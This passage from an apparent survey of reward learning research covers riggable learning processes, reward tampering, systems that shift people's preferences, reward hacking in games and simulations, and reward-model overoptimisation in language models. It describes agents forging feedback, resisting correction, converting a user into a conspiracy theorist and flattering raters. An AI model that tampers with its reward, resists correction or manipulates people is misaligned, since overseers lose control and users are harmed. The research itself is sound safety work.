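A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father equally likely to say either, so the expected reward is the average of the first two rows, which is R_B, as it should be. But the first row penalises success as a doctor, although neither parent suggested a penalty. The environments can be just as strange, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that some may have to be "impossible". For the chess game, the environments include worlds where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails if it swaps them. The equivalent uninfluenceable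 process leaves the best policies unchanged, so an agent using it would still swap the rewards and lose on purpose.

A further pair of results concerns an agent that accepts less reward under every candidate. Policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to policy π if, from some point on,

R(h) > R(h′) for every candidate R

whenever h is a history that π could produce and h′ is one that π′ could produce. If a process is unriggable, the best policy never does this. If it is riggable, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions that makes the best policy do it. A relabelling, σ, replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, and it leaves the link between evidence and conclusions alone. In symbols,

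ρ is riggable ⇔ for some σ, the best policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty

A riggable process may therefore do no harm with its present candidates, but the same way of learning would cause harm with others.

A sacrifice can occur when the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother subtracts 1 from both reward functions.

| Choice | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function learned | Score that counts |
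|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever reward function is right. The child still asks the mother, because under its learning process asking her scores 9 and asking the father scores 1. The child would make the same choice with any penalty below 9.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own and put it in the envelope. If the designers instead specify the reward function that would have been there if they had never switched the agent on, a forgery is useless, because it provides no information about what that function would have been.

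In general, designers pick a default policy π₀ and ask what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The result depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

The experiment uses a 4-by-3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and taking the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D. Each turn subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, its reward function is half R_B and half R_D. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its reward function is the one for the career she would name. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000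 runs for each prior.

| Prior | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate | "True" reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
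| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks the mother a needless question. Its training has in effect taught it that she will say "banker", but it gets the full reward for the money only after it hears her say so. Asking her makes the trip five turns long instead of one.

In the second row, the agent avoids asking either parent. Either would say "doctor", which would leave it with at most 0.7. Without an answer, it keeps its mixed reward function, under which the money is worth 5.

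In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent averages 5.2 in those cases. When they disagree, it follows the father and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

"True" in this table means "according to the mother". The researchers stipulated that her answer was correct, though nothing in the grid makes her a better judge than the father. If they had chosen his answer instead, the agent that asks him would truly earn 5.2, and one that asked only the mother would average 2.25. The refusal to ask is the more convincing failure, because both parents would say "doctor" and the −0.1 is the same whichever of them is right. The grid is so small that simple arithmetic gives the best policies, and the runs mainly confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them.

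To use the remedy, designers must choose the default policy beforehand and define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The agent must then predict what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback for joint learning, which relies on such modifications. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify. They also give an algebraic method that makes any process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action. But the method can produce combinations like 1.5R − 0.5R′, and an unriggable process can still fail as the chess agent's does.

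A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more basic objection. Suppose the reward function is certain to be how much the human teacher smiles. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change which reward function it learns. The agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling, so an uninfluenceable process doesn't necessarily protect the people whose reactions determine the reward.

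### Judging plans by the current reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the reward function as part of the agent's surroundings, for instance a program on a nearby computer that people occasionally update. They call inappropriate influence on the reward function or the process that updates it reward tampering. In feedback tampering, one form of this, the agent influences the data or updates that train the reward function, for example by forging an update from its manufacturer.

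In their main example, a robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the program. The robot can also walk round the user, or step on two switches that reverse the reward for rocks and for diamonds. What it does depends on how it judges its plans:

| How the robot judges a plan | What the robot does |
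|---|---|
| By whatever reward program is running at each later step | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the current program, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By the current program, as if that program would always control its actions | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
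| By the user's actual wishes, with the update as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| By the program that would have resulted from going to the user and staying there | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The first robot is a standard reinforcement learning agent. It maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward program at step t, so it can gain by changing Θₜ. At step k, the next two robots maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses their current reward program. Neither gains by installing a program that gives higher rewards, because the current program does not reward doing so.

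The second robot still has a reason to resist correction, because it foresees that a corrected robot would stop collecting rocks, which is bad by its current standard. The third robot ignores this effect when it plans, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues report that the training algorithm may determine which kind of robot designers get. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the reward, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

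The guarantee for the third robot assumes that the reward program scores only the state of the world and that it affects the world only through the robot's actions. The second assumption fails if, for instance, other agents can read the program. The robot may then have an incentive to change the program to convince them that it will cooperate. The robot also doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may do something irreversible just before one arrives.

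The fourth robot does prepare, since it plans for several possible rewards. Assistance games work this way, with the person's goal fixed from the start. Under assumptions like those above, the robot's only incentive concerning the user's data is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this could include interrogating the user by force. The robot may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a wrong model of the user.

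The fifth robot uses the counterfactual remedy and doesn't need that model, but it too can ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the default policy in CoastRunners were to leave the boat at the starting line. Nobody would then have seen the boat circling in the lagoon, so nobody would have changed the score to prevent it. A counterfactual agent could therefore disregard a real change to the score.

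Everitt and colleagues propose combining the approaches. The agent would learn what the user wants but ignore any future changes to the learning process when it plans. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward program without changing the program. In a version of the rocks and diamonds example, the robot can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the robot's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. A robot that remembers taping on the pictures has no reason to believe the diamonds are real. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the robot can exploit the errors.

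These designs remove only the incentive to tamper. An agent steering a boat can still go wrong without tampering if it gets points for hitting targets.

### When the system changes what people want

Armstrong et al. and Everitt et al. look for a reward that the agent can't affect. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that such a reward may not exist, because people's preferences change and an AI system can be one of the causes. In their model, a person has a state θ that covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and R_θ is the person's reward function in that state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action may then be good by one R_θ and bad by another, and designers have to decide which one to judge it by.

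In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them at first, and seeing the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets a total of 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. Its best policy is to convert him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

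Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where an irreversible action moves a person from state θ₁ to state θ₂. Let r₁ be the highest average reward per step that the system can achieve if it never takes that action, and r₂ an average that it can achieve afterwards. If r₂ is greater than r₁, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Making the change may lose some reward, but the system loses it only once and gains from the change at every later step.

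A short horizon removes some of these incentives, since a one-step system would leave Bob alone. But it creates others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which raises a user's engagement today and erodes their trust later. Only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues argue that freezing the reward at the start may not solve the problem, even though the system can then no longer gain by changing the judgements that determine the reward. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers fit the reward model, the best policy keeps him one. If he recovers by chance, it converts him again, against his new wishes. Refitting the model from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because if Bob has seen only conspiracy theories, he may ask for more of them.

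The system may also have to change a person to satisfy the frozen reward. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he later judges that life to be worth −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

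| Rule | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even with a one-step horizon |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the system | Can still push Derek into poetry |
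| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one state chosen by the designers as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could be in must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

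They see ordinary RLHF for language models as closest to the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which may give the model an incentive to flatter or mislead the raters. The natural-shifts rule resembles the counterfactual remedy, with inaction as the default policy. It fails in Derek's case as the smiling example would predict, because the system can't affect which judgement counts but can still change the person to score well by that judgement.

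The examples are tiny, and they assume that the system knows every possible reward function and how its actions change people. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since choosing a rule is still difficult even with full knowledge. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons, which he dislikes at first but values once he can play. The rewards are still −100 and then +100, so a rule based only on the rewards treats the lessons and the conspiracy theories alike.

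## Experiments in games and simulated robots

In a video game or a simulated robot task, researchers can hide the true score from the learner and use it afterwards to measure how good the policy is. This lets them test whether a policy exploits a frozen reward, and whether further feedback stops it. Most of these experiments replace the human rater with a program that compares behavior using the true score, which makes it easy to collect thousands of comparisons.

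### Gathering every comparison at the start

Christiano and colleagues run the three processes in their system asynchronously. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then falls to half its initial level after 2 million time steps and to a quarter after 6 million. In the Atari games, they fit the reward to only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones still have enough influence once many have accumulated. With 700 comparisons by people, the system's policies did nearly as well on eight robot tasks as policies trained on the true reward.

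The version that gathered every comparison at the start did poorly. In the robot tests, it used 700 simulated comparisons, and the results are averages of five runs. The Atari results are averages of three runs, with 5,000 simulated comparisons for this version and 5,500 for the full system.

The early version failed in Pong, where a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by missing it. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies could repeat the same sequence forever. An untrained agent loses many more points than it wins, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. With continued feedback, raters would have seen the endless rallies, and comparing one with a clip of a winning shot would have taught the reward model to favor scoring.

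This version froze the reward at a bad time, when the only behaviour to compare came from an untrained policy. A reward model kept until the end of joint learning has been trained on much better behaviour, so it might be safe to freeze. Two later studies tested this.

### Reusing a jointly learned reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games. The policy first imitated an expert's demonstrations, then trained jointly with a reward model. The fullest schedule used 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training, mostly from a simulated rater. The researchers then froze the learned reward models and trained new policies on them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye eventually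 got high predicted scores but low actual ones.

Private Eye is weaker evidence against freezing the reward than the other two games. In that game, feedback seriously hurt performance even when the reward and policy were learned together, unless the system also generated comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model jointly, froze the reward model, and used it to train new policies from scratch. One set of tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

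| | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps for the original policy | 1 million | 8 million |
| Steps between rounds of comparisons | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Total comparisons | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Behaviour in the comparisons | From poor to good | Mostly good |
| Original policy's true return | Lower | Higher |
| New policies' true return | Higher | Lower |

The setting that produced the best original policy produced the worst reward model for training a new one. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that when a policy improves a lot between rounds, it soon produces only good clips, so raters rarely compare bad behaviour with mediocre behaviour. The reward model would then give poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. In a small grid world, however, longer training did not make new policies worse.

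In another grid world, with 20 by 20 cells, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Because the original policy learns to do so, few comparisons show the outside, and a neural network trained on them can predict almost any reward there. Sometimes it predicts a higher reward than any available inside, which a new policy can exploit. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and the worst earned close to nothing.

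Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this grid world. All the new policies did at least as well as the originals, although averaging made little difference to the originals. The models were trained on similar data inside and made similar predictions there, but their errors outside varied. Suppose the best true reward is 10, and one model predicts 12 for an outside cell while the other four predict 0. The average is 2.4, which is below 10, so the policy no longer heads for that cell. Averaging wouldn't help if all five models made the same mistake, for instance because they were all missing the same input.

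The results suggest that a jointly learned reward model may be accurate only in situations visited by the policy trained with it. This matters less during joint learning, because errors tend to get corrected. If the model overrates a situation, the policy goes there, raters see the result, and the next update lowers the estimate. JIRP corrects invented rewards in the same way. Once the model is frozen, the policy still goes wherever the model overrates, but there are no new comparisons to correct the estimate.

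Someone who only needs the original policy in its original environment can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has learned a policy from preferences rather than a reward. The method also leaves designers without a reliable reward for training a stronger agent. They recommend that researchers routinely test a learned reward by training new policies on it, since the original policy's score can't reveal the problem.

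A faulty reward model doesn't always produce a bad policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers fitted a reward model to an expert's experience in one grid world, then used it in another with an extra goal. Its predictions were far from the true rewards, yet policies trained on it earned almost the same return as those trained on the true reward. The researchers describe this as partly luck. In another case, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

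### Relabelling old experience

Many efficient learning algorithms are off-policy, meaning they store past experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each stored step normally includes the reward the agent received at the time. In joint learning, the reward model changes during training, so stored rewards go out of date. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which train only on fresh behaviour but need much more of it.

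Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made off-policy learning work with a changing reward model by recalculating the reward for every step in the replay buffer whenever they updated the model. Suppose the old model gave an action a reward of 5 and the new one gives it −5. If nine tenths of the action's stored examples carry the old value, their average reward is 4, so the agent keeps learning that the action is good. After recalculation, the average is −5. Ibarz and colleagues got the same result by storing no rewards and calculating them from the current model when needed.

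PEBBLE also changes what raters see first. Clips of an untrained policy show more or less random movement, which is hard to judge and not very informative. PEBBLE therefore trains the agent to seek unfamiliar states before asking for any comparisons. At this stage, the reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of its distance from one of its nearest neighbours among the states visited so far. Lee and colleagues report that the complete method outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and object-handling tasks.

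Relabelling makes the old experience consistent with the current reward model, but it can't correct that model's errors. McKinney and colleagues relabelled their buffers in the same way, without the initial search for variety, and still couldn't reliably train new policies with their reward models.

### Written rewards and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues studied rewards that people write by hand. They built nine proxy rewards, which they sorted into three types, across four environments: simulated traffic, a COVID epidemic, the treatment of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

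| Type | Fault | Example from the traffic tasks | Proxies tested | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Counts the right things with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Uses a different measure for the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Measures over too small an area or period | Speed only near the place where cars merge | 1 | 1 |

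For each proxy reward, Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times as big as the smallest. For five proxies, larger policies earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the policy switched abruptly to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size, which they call a phase transition.

The clearest case is a car that joins a highway from a side road. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small policies merge and slow the traffic down a little. Large policies stop the car on the side road and never merge. Suppose ten highway cars travel at 30 metres per second if nobody merges, and all eleven cars travel at 25 if the car merges. Stopping gives an average speed of about 27, so it scores higher on the proxy than merging, even though the stopped car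 never completes its commute.

A designer who tested this proxy on small policies would have seen good behaviour and no sign of the problem. In this task the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated across episodes, so someone able to measure the true reward could have detected the problem. But correlation isn't a reliable test, because Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the two were positively correlated.

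Training length and the precision of a policy's actions can matter as well as its size. In Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane along a river, one proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Larger policies did no harm with this proxy, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. In one traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

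The count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the epidemic, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward also penalized the political damage from restrictions that people can't yet see a reason for. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment for a patient who couldn't afford much. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so by this standard preventing one visit justifies at most about 4,200 extra units. Many people would call the proxy the better goal. The traffic failure is more convincing because hardly anyone would want a car that never merges.

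Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect bad policies without access to the true reward. It compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy of moderate quality. They measured how often the program gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance. For the epidemic task, the figure was 88 percent with one measure of how much the actions differed and 45 percent with another. Each of the three measures they report fell below 60 percent on at least one task, so nobody could have known in advance which to trust. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task.

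### Repairing a written reward by marking bad behaviour

The policies in these tests trained on fixed proxies, and nobody tried to correct the proxies along the way. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, automate the usual cycle in which a designer watches an agent, finds a fault and edits the reward. Their method, ITERS, repeats these steps:

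1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
2. The user sees the ten episodes that score best under that reward and marks any stretch of bad behaviour.
3. The user explains each mark by naming an important feature or action, or by giving a rule.
4. ITERS generates 10,000 similar stretches by keeping what the explanation mentions and randomising the rest.
5. A neural network learns to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of this kind, and the agent's reward falls in proportion.

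Showing the best-scoring episodes makes sense because a policy that exploits the reward will do so in those episodes. The explanation lets a single mark cover many cases. The network also takes the last five or seven steps together as input, so it can penalise patterns over time, which a reward for a single step couldn't do.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with simulated users on three tasks:

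| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the simulated user marks | Rounds | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal in a 5-by-5 grid | A step forward costs 1, but turning is free | Four turns in a row | 50 | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | No penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 50 | 123.33 |
| Managing a shop's stock | Deliveries cost nothing | More than five orders in seven days | 30 | 4.34 |

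In the grid, reaching the goal is worth only 1. An agent that gets there in two steps scores −1, while one that spins on the spot scores 0, so the original agent spins forever. After the corrections, the agents in the grid and the shop did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the highway, the corrected agent changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward, but it needed many more marks because cars can weave between lanes in many different ways.

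Success depended on λ, which controls how strongly the predicted marks reduce the reward. In the grid, the best of the four values tried was 0.1. At 0.01 and 0.05, the agent was still worse after 50 rounds than the one trained on the true reward. At 0.2 it improved more slowly than at 0.1, perhaps because heavy penalties discouraged good actions too. The researchers chose λ by trial, and the average numbers of marks are for the best values they found. A real user would have to find a suitable value by watching the agent. The simulated users also knew exactly what was wrong and could state it precisely, and doing both is a large part of repairing a reward.

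### Repairing a written reward by comparison

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* asks less of the user, who only has to say which of two episodes is better. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written proxy and learns a correction:

repaired reward = written proxy + g

where g is a neural network that looks at each step. In every round, PBRR trains a policy on the current repaired reward and collects episodes from it. It also collects episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The user compares every episode from one policy with every episode from the other, and PBRR fits a new g to all the comparisons so far.

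Many corrections can fit the same comparison. Suppose the proxy gives a reckless episode 10 and a careful one 6, but the user prefers the careful one. Adding 5 to the careful episode would put them in the right order, and so would subtracting 5 from the reckless one. PBRR favours subtracting because it assumes that proxies usually go wrong by overrating something. It also keeps the correction g close to zero wherever the proxy already agreed with the user. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so that the comparisons can outweigh them if the assumption is false. In experiments without these biases, the repaired reward wrongly favoured some of the reference policy's poor actions, and the results were worse and less stable.

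The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations from Pan and colleagues, and on a grid world in which an agent has to water tomatoes. In the grid world, visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the proxy reward depends on how they look. In the diabetes task, the researchers swapped the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health the true reward.

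| Task | Episodes from each policy per round | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 19 | 361 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Diabetes | 39 | 1,521 |
| Epidemic | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in all the tasks except traffic, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it performed at least as well as every alternative in all four tasks, and better than its own reference policy. In a larger set of nine runs, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic.

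One alternative to PBRR also learned a correction to the proxy, but it compared only episodes from the policy being trained, and it worked badly even with a lot of data. If that policy exploits the proxy in every episode, the user can only choose between two bad episodes and can't show the learner anything better. A rater comparing two CoastRunners boats circling the same lagoon would have the same problem. PBRR's reference policy gives the user different behaviour to compare, and it doesn't need to be good. PBRR did about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

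Another alternative kept the proxy and limited how far the policy could move from the reference policy. It also did worse, because the reference policy was mediocre and a policy that stays close to it can't be much better.

The other methods often got worse as they received more comparisons, since a small change in the reward can change the best policy completely. Some eventually caught up with PBRR, but their results went up and down from round to round, so a designer without the true score would not know when to stop.

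The repaired rewards also passed, at least in part, the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. New policies trained on them came close to the best achievable true return in the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks. With much longer training, the results stayed about as good in traffic, improved in the epidemic task and eventually got worse in the diabetes task. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies that helped to repair the reward. The correction therefore depends on how long the new policy trains, much as a jointly learned reward depends on the policy that trained with it.

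PBRR needs a proxy that contains some information. When the researchers replaced the proxy in the tomato task with a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not recover good behaviour, and they suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. With a proxy that was too harsh, penalising visits to some of the tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best result but needed more comparisons.

The number of comparisons is a serious obstacle to using PBRR with people. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds to compare clips of one or two seconds. At five seconds per comparison, one round of the epidemic task would take nearly nine hours, and it would really take much longer because people would be comparing whole epidemics instead of short clips. Since there are only 158 different episodes, ranking them might take less time than comparing every pair.

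### An assistant with a huge number of possible goals

PBRR and ITERS alternate between correcting the reward and training a policy on it, whereas in an assistance game a single policy both learns about the reward and acts on what it has learned. Earlier assistance games were very small.

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in the video game Minecraft. A person wants to build a structure out of blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Their shared reward measures how much closer their actions bring the blocks to the intended structure. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If they were all equally likely, identifying one would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no answers, so the assistant has to start helping long before it knows the whole plan.

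They trained an assistant with their algorithm, AssistanceZero, and tested it on structures that had not appeared in training. The assistant completed about 27 percent of the goal structure, while the simulated person took 158 actions on average. It was more effective than one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

This shows that the number of possible goals need not rule out assistance games. It provides less evidence about the effects of mistaken assumptions, because the evaluation used a fixed model of the person, which the researchers had trained to imitate human players. The set of possible goals also included every structure the person might want, so the failures Carey describes, in which the right goal is missing from the set, can't occur in this test.

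### Real and simulated raters

Christiano and colleagues are among the few to compare people directly with simulated raters. On the robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as simulated feedback to equally efficient. On most Atari games, it worked as well or slightly worse, and often did about as well as simulated feedback that used 40 percent fewer comparisons. They suggest that human feedback sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, judged differently from one another, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. In Q*bert, the system never learned to finish the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

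Feedback from people sometimes worked better than feedback from the simulation. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes other cars by chance, so it seldom receives the game's own reward. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the game score. For the simulated robot Ant, raters were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which also helped.

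One experiment on the tomato task tested PBRR with a simulated rater that made more random mistakes. The rater was half as sensitive to differences in return, so its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90 percent of the time fell to 75 percent. PBRR's results got worse. The rater's errors still followed the Bradley–Terry formula that PBRR assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how PBRR would handle people who are consistently wrong about something.

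The tasks are also simple in ways that make the reward easier to learn. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of quantities that the reward model receives as input, so the model can almost certainly represent the right reward. When a learned reward fails there, the likely cause is missing or unbalanced data, and collecting more comparisons where they are lacking should help. More comparisons might not help on a task where the model can't represent what people care about.

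A simulated rater also can't be fooled by how a clip looks. The policy affects which clips the rater receives, but the program compares them by their true score. In the tomato task, a person watching the screen might believe that the sprinkler had watered everything and prefer that episode, while the simulated rater would use the true score, which counts the tomatoes as dry.

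## Experiments on retraining reward models for language models

Unlike a game, a conversation has no built-in score. Researchers who study reward learning in language models therefore either pay people to judge answers or use a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. In the second setup, the gold model labels comparisons between answers, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy is trained on the proxy's scores. The researchers can then compare the proxy's score for any answer with the gold score.

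The first comparisons are usually between answers from an early version of the policy. Suppose that version writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones tend to be better because they explain more. The reward model can learn that longer is better, and no comparison contradicts this because none includes a 1,000-word answer. Training then pushes the policy towards 1,000-word answers, where the rule no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to explain this failure, and reports cases of trained policies writing very long answers where a short one would have been better.

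### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation means training on a learned reward past the point where the intended reward stops rising. Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion, trained on up to 90,000 comparisons. They optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

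Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's average gold reward to 0. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted the formula

gold reward = d(a − b d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold reward is 0.9 at d = 1, reaches its peak of 2.5 at d = 5, and is back to 0 at d = 10. Someone who stopped at 5 would get the most this reward model can offer, and someone who continued to 10 would lose all of it. These coefficients only show the shape of the curve. The peak is at a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while the experiments went up to 60,000 answers, a divergence of about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the rest.

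For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was

gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

with different values of a and b. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method says little about the other.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't help, but four times as much data did. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

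Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's score, so choosing answers with high scores also favours those whose noise happened to be high. When the noise varies as much as the true quality and both follow normal distributions, only half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation still helps. The gold reward falls only if there is another kind of error, which they think comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data.

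Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. If the comparisons stay fixed, the policy can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to those in the dataset, and found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

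### Early attempts to keep the feedback coming

The Atari agents that received every comparison at the start did poorly, and researchers soon tested whether language models had the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on the choices of paid labellers, who picked the best of four texts. In online training, the labellers judged the current policy's texts throughout, and the system refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. In offline training, every text they judged came from the original model.

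The two versions did about equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style when trained with 5,000 labels. With 60,000 labels for summarization, labellers preferred the online version's summaries for 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71 percent for the Reddit posts. The style tasks needed little data, which may be why fresh feedback mattered less there. The size of the online version's advantage is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs and repeating them with human labellers was expensive.

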